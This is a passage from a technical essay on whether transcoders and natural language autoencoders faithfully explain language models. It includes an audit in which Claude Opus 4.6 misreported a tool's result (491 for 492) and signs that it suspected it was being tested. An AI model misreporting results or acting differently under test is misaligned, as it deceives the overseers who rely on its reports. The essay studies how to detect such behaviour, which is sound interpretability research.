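Top-1 agreement also depends heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched its target on 98.7% of tokens, compared with 50% for the replacement for the 18-layer model. But the test of the 18-layer model left out every prompt on which the target network was at least 80% confident, while the 98.7% comes from prompts written for a particular set of memory tasks. The paper concludes from the 98.7% that a poor replacement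 cannot explain why the small model seemed to lack a type of circuit found in larger ones. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can predict the right token and still compute it through different features. The high agreement does make it unlikely that the replacement lost information the model needed for its answer.

A better reconstruction does not always give better predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B. The simpler replacement keeps only the most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero. On its own it did badly, with an FVU above 1. After they trained a single linear map to correct its output, its KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, though its FVU remained substantially higher. Further corrections lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski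 infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while the usual transcoder loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. Still, it shows that we can't use FVU as a proxy for agreement in predictions.

### How errors compound

Reconstruction error measures how well a transcoder does when it reads the target network's own activations. In a complete replacement model, each layer instead reads a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already distorted, and the transcoder never saw such inputs in training. Suppose each replaced layer adds a new error of 0.05, relative to activations of size 1, and multiplies the error it receives by a factor $g$. The error after layer $\ell$ is then

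$$e_\ell = g\,e_{\ell-1} + 0.05$$

| | After 1 layer | After 6 layers | After 12 layers | After 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers dampen errors ($g = 0.9$) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Layers pass errors on ($g = 1$) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Layers amplify errors ($g = 1.1$) | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 2.28 |

Testing each layer separately would give an error of 0.05 at every layer in all three cases. But with slight amplification, the accumulated error after 12 layers is larger than the activations. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that all the errors point in the same direction. If their directions were random and $g$ were 1, they would partly cancel, and the total after 18 layers would be about 0.21 instead of 0.90.

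*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) studies a network that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Replacing the MLPs in the last few layers barely changed the network's performance, but replacing them in every layer and for every patch made it worse. A high score when one layer is replaced is therefore not enough to justify an explanation that spans all the layers.

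### Why an exact match proves nothing

The local replacement model keeps errors from compounding, but its exact agreement with the target network is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses, so the match would be perfect even if the transcoder always output zero.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case close to this extreme. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, full of scrambled words and random capitals, for password-stealing software. The local replacement model reproduces the refusal exactly, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes. The researchers could see refusal-related features at the start of the reply but could not trace what had activated them.

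The size of the corrections is informative, however. If most of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes, the features explain little of the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry for a target and a source is the share of the target's input that comes from that source. The powers of $A$ give the strength of longer paths, so the total influence over paths of every length is

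$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come directly from errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Suppose a graph is a chain in which every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ with two links from prompt to output and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ with four.

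| Replacement model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoders, one prompt, 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, same prompt and model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (*CLT-Forge*) | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 0.617 | 0.902 |

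The first two rows differ a lot in replacement score but hardly at all in completeness, as expected from the chain example if the cross-layer graph simply has shorter paths. On another prompt, the capital analogy about Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But by shortening paths, the cross-layer transcoder may also have left out the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Part of its advantage in replacement score may therefore come from a property that makes it less faithful.

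The scores also don't simply follow reconstruction error. Of the four methods that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst FVU, at 32.17%, had the second-best replacement score. Pruning a graph can also lower its score, because influence from deleted nodes counts as error. For one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to the default 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. A score for the full graph therefore overstates how much the pruned, published diagram explains.

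Even perfect scores would not establish a shared mechanism. In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs, the replacement's features did not correspond to the target's neurons, but it gave the right output for every combination of 0 and 1. Error nodes would have nothing to correct, so both scores would be 1.0. As Shabalin and Piotrowski note, a graph made of all the target network's own neurons would also get a replacement score of 1.0, so the score cannot be used to distinguish the true mechanism from a false one that fits. For Claude Opus 4.6, low scores would have been a reason for doubt, since activity related to deception could then have influenced the answer through an unlabeled error node. High scores would only have shown that the features accounted for the answer 491, not that Opus 4.6 reached it the same way the replacement did.

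### The same answers for different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how likely models that agree in their predictions are to also agree in what those predictions depend on. They wanted to know whether an open model can stand in for a closed one, such as GPT-4o, whose internal activations outsiders can't see. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

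For predictions, they recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They call this change the sentence's attribution. For the open models, they also compared attention and the change that each deletion caused in the final internal vector. If that change is $\Delta z$ and $v$ is the direction that separates "yes" from "no", the attribution is

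$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Two models can therefore react to a deletion with equally large internal changes and still disagree about its effect, if the changes point in different directions relative to $v$. The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models as $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain:

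| Compared between models | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Attention (average) | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of the internal change | 0.201 | 0.019 |

Agreement in predictions was a poor guide to agreement in attributions, particularly for single words, and agreement in attention was an even worse guide. The models attended to nearly the same sentences, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's attributions. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, attended to the same places as the larger models in its family but often gave different answers.

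Chlenski and colleagues point out that part of the gap between predictions and attributions comes from how they pooled the questions. If two models both give high log-odds when the answer is "yes" and low ones when it is "no", their predictions form two distant clusters, and a line through both fits well even if the models' confidence is unrelated within each cluster. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those that both models answered correctly, the medians were 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for attributions. A high overall score for predictions can therefore mean little more than that both models usually get the answer right, and the study doesn't show that models always agree more about answers than about reasons.

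When a single sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance. On the remaining questions the figure was 47%, a difference that is lost in the averages. Agreement was no higher on the questions where Qwen was most confident, so its confidence did not indicate whether an explanation would transfer to GPT-4o.

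A transcoder has an advantage over Qwen and GPT-4o, which were trained separately, because it is trained to match the target network at every layer. These numbers therefore don't measure how unfaithful replacement models are. Deleting a sentence also shows only which parts of the input matter, and two networks could depend on the same sentence but process it differently. For replacement models too, a high score on one comparison can't substitute for another comparison, even when both seem to measure similarity.

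### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

The reconstruction test is harder to rely on for natural language autoencoders, because they describe activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two modified copies of the target network. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ from one layer and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from $z$ alone. The two are trained together to minimise the average squared distance between $h$ and the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, writing several descriptions and getting a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

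This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model's activations would represent at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The descriptions typically recovered 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

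Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a score checks only whether a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that makes two claims about a state: that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Someone could then delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score much. An intervention like the one on the Dallas prompt could distinguish the true claim from the false one, because they predict different behaviour when the state is changed.

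*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment on the Alignment Forum, tested a version of this argument on Qwen2.5-7B. It trained one autoencoder in the normal way and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal one explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%, although a Claude model judged 99.3% of the second one's claims implausible. Even in the normal one, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while its reconstructions improved.

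In the false descriptions, Claude still quoted the last word of the passage correctly almost every time, which may explain most of the result. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, the part about the last word, reached 67%. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar problem, in which a small identifying detail produces the score and the rest of the text gets credit for it. Training for reconstruction does remove statements that carry no information about the activation, but it can keep false ones that do. When the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, because it used up space without distinguishing one activation from another.

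The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and autoencoders for larger models do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's general theme were accurate, but only 24% of those about specific details were. That autoencoder recovered 61% of the variance, less than the one for Qwen, yet its claims were more often accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. They could check only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely lowered the score, which suggests that they don't rely on a hidden code but doesn't show that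 they are true. They advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens, treating them as hypotheses and testing those by other means.

Other evidence strongly supported some of the descriptions. In one case, the descriptions suggested that, at the end of a poem's first line, Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and similar words in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into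 English but not the reply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the method to the audit in which Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of the tool's 492. The descriptions mentioned an answer worked out in advance, and mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the false report. This fits the audit's conclusion, and they cite the attribution graph as confirmation. The agreement is some evidence, because the two methods describe the model's activity in very different terms and their results could easily have differed. But both methods depend on components trained to reconstruct activations, and neither check tested whether changing something inside Opus 4.6 would change the report.

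Independent checks are hardest to find for the claims auditors care about most. The descriptions often suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested even though it hadn't said so. These signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to become rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, so the results show that something in the model tracks the difference, but not that it is a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents auditing a model with a hidden objective, and some of the agents found the objective without seeing the training data. The researchers could confirm this finding because other researchers had planted the objective.

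## Checking that both models pass through the same intermediate steps

Two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways, so psychologists also look for evidence about the intermediate steps. Pylyshyn calls this intermediate-state evidence. If a theory describes human problem solving as a program, researchers can check whether people reach the same partial solutions as the program, in the same order.

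### Thinking aloud

Suppose one program adds 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, while another rounds 59 up to 60, adds, and subtracts 1 from the sum. Both answer 95, but the first produces a 15 and a carried 1 along the way, and the second produces a 96. To find out which program describes a particular person, a researcher can ask that person to think aloud. Saying "ninety-six, minus one" would count against the school method. Newell and Simon used such transcripts to develop and test their theories of problem solving, a technique called protocol analysis. Eye tracking can give similar evidence without words, since someone using the school method should look at the 6 and the 9 first.

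Psychologists have to treat subjects' remarks about their own responses differently from other behaviour. When a subject in a button-pressing experiment says "oops, I meant the other one", psychologists take the remark as a report about the process behind the button press and mark the trial as an error, rather than recording the remark as another response for the theory to predict.

Pylyshyn warns that people thinking aloud sometimes describe what they think they did instead of what they actually did, and many steps never reach awareness. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", readers take "he" to be John. If the sentence ends "because he wanted to read it", they take "he" to be Fred. They choose using what they know about books and gifts, but they rarely notice the inference, so they usually can't report it. Thinking aloud works best for slow, deliberate tasks such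 as crosswords and chess, and is of little use for rapid processes such as visual perception.

The reasoning that language models write out before answering has a similar weakness. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention cases where a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the written reasoning left out the hint's effect.

### When every state can be read

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network on any input, so they don't have to rely on reports and they avoid psychologists' main problem, which is missing data. But the match they find is weaker evidence that the two models work the same way. If a program written to solve a puzzle shares a person's partial solutions, the match is informative because the program wasn't fitted to them. Researchers train a transcoder to match the target network's activations, so we should expect a good match on ordinary text whether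 or not the two work the same way.

Training limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the network it explains. Olah argued this by comparing the two to sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every step. A transcoder also has only one nonlinear step of its own in which to produce each prediction.

However, a program could match a sorting program's memory at every step without sorting anything. Insertion sort takes the list 3 4 1 2 through the states 3 4 1 2, 1 3 4 2 and 1 2 3 4. Another program could recognise the starting list and copy stored snapshots of these three states into memory one after another. The difference would appear only if someone changed the list halfway, for example by replacing the final 2 in 1 3 4 2 with a 0. Insertion sort would then finish with 0 1 3 4, and the other program would still produce 1 2 3 4.

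A cross-layer transcoder can also predict a later layer's output correctly without using anything the layers in between have computed, because a feature that reads the residual stream at the first layer can write directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers. A transcoder that covers only one layer has to read the residual stream at that layer.

### A network with two steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Georg Lange and colleagues showed that this happens in a network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

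$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. If $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, then $e=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$ and $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$, while $f$ and $g$ both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3)=0$. The second layer computes $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1)=1$, so the whole expression is true.

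Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. For comparison, they also trained a separate transcoder for each of the two layers. Both replacements reconstructed the network perfectly. The separate transcoder for the second layer took $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as input and was active only when the whole expression was true, like the real neuron. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder had no active second-layer features on any input. Eight first-layer features did the whole computation as a kind of lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the incorrect outputs.

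A simplified lookup table makes the shortcut easier to calculate. Give the replacement one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one pair differs. The feature for the input above is

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

This feature equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15, because flipping any one sign lowers the sum by 2. It writes 1 to $e$ and $h$ in the first layer's output and 1 to $i$ in the second layer's output. If only one pair differs in an input, the feature for that input writes a single intermediate value and nothing to $i$. If neither pair differs, no feature is active and all the outputs are correctly 0.

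This replacement is right about both layers in all 16 cases. Now suppose someone sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer has run and before the second layer reads it:

| | Target network | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e, f, g, h$ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| $i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $i$ after $e$ is set to 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | 0 | 1 |

The target network's answer changes to false because the second layer's input now indicates only one differing pair. The lookup table's answer stays true because the first layer already supplied it. A researcher reading the replacement's attribution graph would conclude that the inputs determine the answer directly and that $e$ and $h$ are by-products.

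This case also shows why it matters that one state causes the next. On ordinary inputs, the two models go through corresponding states in the same order, so they would meet Buller's definition of strong equivalence if we judged only those runs and counted each layer as one step. But they fail Chalmers's requirement that the first state cause the second, because the lookup table's state after the first layer has no effect on its state after the second.

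Ameisen and colleagues describe a practical difficulty with the same cause. To test a cross-layer feature, a researcher might add everything it writes to the target network's activations. But in the target network, what the feature writes to one layer may cause what it writes to the next, so adding both would count the effect twice. In the small network, setting all four inputs to +1 makes every later value 0. Adding the outputs of $z$ raises $e$ and $h$ to 1, from which the second layer computes $i=1$, and the feature's own contribution then raises $i$ to 2.

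One objection to the experiment was that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer account might also be faithful. Lange replied that the real circuit has two separate steps and that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the network solved the task, which perfect reconstruction alone does not do. Lange is right about this network, but whether the difference matters to someone who only needs correct predictions depends on how they want to use the explanation.

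Separate transcoders have less freedom, but they could also have learned the wrong mechanism. The residual stream still carries $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ when it reaches the second layer, so a transcoder there could have bypassed $e$ to $h$ and detected the four true inputs directly, using four features like $z$. That would have given a perfect reconstruction with the same average number of active features as the correct solution. In this experiment the transcoder learned the correct solution. Still, Olah's limit is weaker than it appears from the sorting comparison whenever old information remains available with the new.

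### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

The target network needs only five neurons for this task, while the simplified lookup table needs 12 features. Training with a sparsity penalty can still lead to the larger solution because the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, and the lookup table has fewer active on average. On a true input, a replacement with one feature per neuron would have three active features ($e$, $h$ and $i$ in the example), while the lookup table has one. Averaged over all 16 inputs, the replacement with one feature per neuron would have 1.25 active features and the lookup table has 0.75.

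Cross-layer transcoders also get a discount on extra outputs. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature adds

$$\lambda\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a\big)$$

to the loss, where $a$ is its activation, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W$ is a single long vector made by joining together everything the feature writes to all layers. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{16}=4$, not 16. The tanh function then flattens the cost further, since it can never exceed 1.

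With $\lambda=c=1$, the penalty on the lookup feature $z$ would be $\tanh\sqrt2=0.89$ if it wrote only to $e$ and $h$. Writing to $i$ as well raises the penalty to $\tanh\sqrt3=0.94$. This shortcut therefore adds 0.05, while the true second step, a separate second-layer feature for $i$, would add $\tanh 1=0.76$, about 15 times as much. In transcoders that instead keep a fixed number of active features, the extra output adds no penalty.

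This shortcut becomes less practical as the problem grows. For an AND of 20 XORs, a network like this one needs 41 neurons, but a lookup table needs more than a million features just for the true cases. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in realistic settings. The shortcuts are most plausible where the same input recurs often, because the transcoder then needs a feature only for that input, not for every possible combination. Olah's absolute-value transcoder also took its shortcut under this condition.

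### Signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders favour shortcuts in language models too, their early features should account for a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active ones. The first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders for each layer, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features at every layer, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from the activations themselves.

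They also made attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, hand-written examples and random passages from the internet. For each layer, they calculated what share of the positive contributions to the most likely next token came from features in that layer or earlier ones. With separate transcoders, this share rose roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive contributions came from features in the first two layers.

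The shortcut theory predicts both results, but neither is strong evidence for it. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent a concept once, at the layer where it first appears, instead of at every layer that repeats it. That alone would move features towards the early layers. The attribution graph then assigns all of a feature's later outputs to the layer where the feature reads its input, which exaggerates the early layers' share. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training may have contributed.

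The most detailed comparison concerns the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in a great many code files. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The two kinds of transcoder give different explanations:

- With separate transcoders, two groups of late features combine. One promotes any form of the word, such as "sell", "sold" or "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The model seems to use its general grammar, with some memorised knowledge of the licence added on top.
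- With the cross-layer transcoder, features that promote forms of "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identify particular tokens. The model seems to have memorised the passage without using its general grammar.

Lange and colleagues looked for the present-tense features in the cross-layer transcoder and found no counterpart. They then tested whether those features were related to grammar in general. The features activated in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and stayed inactive on all 20 control prompts. Setting them slightly below zero changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a licence the researchers had made up, the same change switched the model's predictions to forms like "publishing" and "printing".

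The made-up licence is the best evidence in the paper that the cross-layer transcoder missed something, because a feature that changes verb forms in an unfamiliar text can't simply be part of a memory of the MIT licence. But this test doesn't show how much Gemma relies on grammar when it completes the real licence. Lange concedes that the cross-layer account of this case could be correct, and that the separate transcoders could have added an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. Lange also mentions that cross-layer transcoders generally do badly on memorised sequences, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, so this example may make them look worse than they usually are.

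Separate transcoders can't serve as the standard of truth either, because many of their features change between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features across training runs on the same model. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and these accounted for 30% of all feature activity. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and they accounted for 14%. About 78% of the recurring features corresponded to single neurons in the smallest transcoder, and about half did in the largest. An intermediate step that appears in one transcoder's graph may therefore be absent from another's, even when both are separate transcoders, the less suspect kind. It would help to know whether the present-tense features recur across training runs or match individual neurons in Gemma.

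### Two steps, or one feature built by several layers

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders partly because several layers may build one feature together. When they do, the layers act like one large MLP, and a replacement that shows a single cross-layer feature describes the network better than one that shows a chain of copies.

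Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect such chains. In many models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and the normalisation before each layer scales everything back down. A feature therefore fades gradually, and later layers have to write it again to keep it readable. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, it would be 5.6 times as large after 18 layers, and an old feature would have less than a fifth of its original weight. The seven-step chain of Copenhagen features in their graph seems to be at least partly a case of this. The Denmark features in the same graph represent a different concept, so they would be a separate step in the computation if the 18-layer model really works that way.

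The same cross-layer graph can therefore summarize one network fairly but misdescribe another. Lange and colleagues propose two ways to tell which is happening. The simpler one is to compare the directions in which the layers write. If an early layer's direction is nearly at right angles to the later layer's, the early layer is computing something distinct, not just contributing to the same feature. In the XOR network, $e$ to $h$ each have a different direction from $i$, which suggests two steps. This check takes little compute, but it isn't enough alone, because the later layer might never use what the earlier one wrote.

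The better test is to cut the handoff, which means stopping the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote while leaving everything else in place. If the layers contribute independently, the feature should survive. If the later layer needs the intermediate result, its output should disappear. But amplification falls between the two, as a small example shows:

| | First layer writes | Second layer writes | Final value | Final value with the handoff cut |
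|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 0.5 of the feature | 0.5, based on the original input | 1 | 1 |
| Amplification | 0.5 of the feature | 0.5, based on the first layer's output | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two steps | $e$ and $h$ | $i$, based on $e$ and $h$ | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, both layers write in the same direction, so the first check finds one feature. The second check finds that one layer depends on the other. Both results are correct. A judge can accept a single cross-layer feature here if the explanation is about which concept the network used, but the single feature is misleading if the explanation is about what would happen when something disrupts a layer in the middle.

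A feature's weights don't show how many layers compute it. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma2-2B. They measured how evenly each feature was spread by adding up its dependence on every layer and dividing by its largest dependence on any one layer. The result is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. The average was above 7 when they calculated dependence from the lengths of the vectors the features write, but only about 2 when they blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed. So a feature may have substantial outputs at every layer and still get its value from one or two. The figure of 2 doesn't carry over to cross-layer transcoders, which don't read from all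 their layers as crosscoders do, but the warning about weights does.

The graph in the Opus 4.6 audit used crosscoder features, so it faces a version of this problem. If one feature represented the precomputed answer from the layer where it first appeared to the layer that produced the false report, the graph could not show a step related to deception in between. The absence of such a step from the graph would then be weak evidence that Opus 4.6 has none. Cutting the handoff at the layers in between would be more informative, because the model should still produce the false report if it really came straight from the precomputed answer.

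### Training replacements to keep the steps

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to remove the discount on extra outputs by adding up the lengths of a feature's outputs across layers, instead of taking the length of the joined vector. They had not trained a transcoder this way. Another researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers, and that the penalty was harder to tune.

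The earlier calculation suggests why. With summed lengths, the penalty for the lookup feature would be $\tanh(\sqrt2+1)=0.98$, so the shortcut to $i$ would add 0.10 instead of 0.05. That is still far below the 0.76 for a separate feature, because tanh has already flattened out. Applying tanh to each layer's output separately and then adding the results would make the two penalties equal, but it would also apply the full penalty to features that several layers really build together.

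Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For a network with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the number of sets of output weights from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Long jumps like the one from the opening tokens of the licence to "sell" would become harder. But a window wide enough to be useful would still allow the XOR shortcut, which skips a step between two neighbouring layers. Lange and colleagues also consider penalising an uneven spread of active features across layers, though this could force a transcoder to learn spurious features for layers that do very little.

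Demou and colleagues tested a different approach on crosscoders. They built each feature's weights for the various layers from a shared set of patterns, and randomly blanked out whole layers during training so that features couldn't rely on just one. Reconstruction error fell by 25–50%, and the average spread of the features' real dependence across layers roughly doubled. However, blanking out layers favors features that depend on many of them, so the wider spread doesn't show that the target network computes its features that way. If the network really works in two steps, this training might even make the problem worse.

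A more direct approach is to train the replacement to respond like the target layer when its input changes. Olah proposes adding a penalty on the difference between their Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. Calculating it in full would take a great deal of computation, but it can be estimated with a reasonable amount by comparing how the two models respond to small changes in random directions. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the feature that had memorised a repeated data point, but left some other features slightly distorted.

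Applying the same penalty to each layer of a cross-layer transcoder would expose the XOR shortcut. When both pairs differ, raising $e$ slightly raises the target's $i$ by the same amount, so the corresponding entry in the target's Jacobian is 1. The lookup table has no second-layer features, so its entry is 0. The penalty would be large even though every reconstruction was perfect.

Olah tried this only on small single-layer examples and expects two difficulties in real models. A transcoder might learn features that barely activate but have large weights, which would correct the Jacobian without correcting the mechanism. If the target network uses superposition, its Jacobian also includes many small effects from neurons that serve several features at once. A readable replacement should probably leave these effects out, so a perfect match may be the wrong goal.

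Shabalin and Piotrowski had some success in keeping features close to the network's own parts by adding alignment to neurons as a training goal. Each feature in their transcoders was a combination of a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction. Each transcoder covered only one layer, however, so it could not have taken the cross-layer shortcut anyway. Using a separate transcoder for each layer also remains reasonable where the order of steps matters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally get better replacement scores than separate ones with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically better.

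## Testing whether interventions have the same effects

In an intervention, a researcher sets an internal state to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. This can distinguish mechanisms that look the same in ordinary runs. Suppose two neurons, A and B, always have the same activation on ordinary text, but only A feeds into the output. Every recording would fit the false hypothesis that the output depends on B. The researcher can rule it out by setting B to zero and seeing that the output stays the same.

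Probes have the same weakness as recordings. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the input, such as which US state a city is in, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*.

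### From prediction to comparison

An attribution graph makes predictions that researchers can test in four steps:

1. They choose a feature, or a group of related features, that is active on the prompt.
2. They use the graph to predict which later features and output tokens will get stronger or weaker if this feature changes.
3. They run the target network on the same prompt, but change what the feature contributes to the MLP outputs.
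4. They compare the effects in the target network with the prediction.

The third step needs both models. The target network has no component that corresponds to the feature, so researchers take the feature's output direction from the replacement model and add or subtract it in the target network. To change the feature's activation from 2 to −2, they subtract four times that direction.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so its effect could be counted twice when it is altered. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold them at those values. After the last layer in the range, the target network computes its MLP outputs normally. Attention patterns stay as they were on the unaltered prompt, as in the graph.

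Part of an intervention's result is almost certain to match the graph's prediction. Suppose feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C promotes a word. If the direction A writes has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction B detects, changing A from 2 to −2 lowers B's input by 1.2. Researchers would see this drop even if the target network computed nothing like B, because they added one known vector and measured it with another. Ameisen and colleagues say that B's response comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted.

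### Dallas, Texas and Austin

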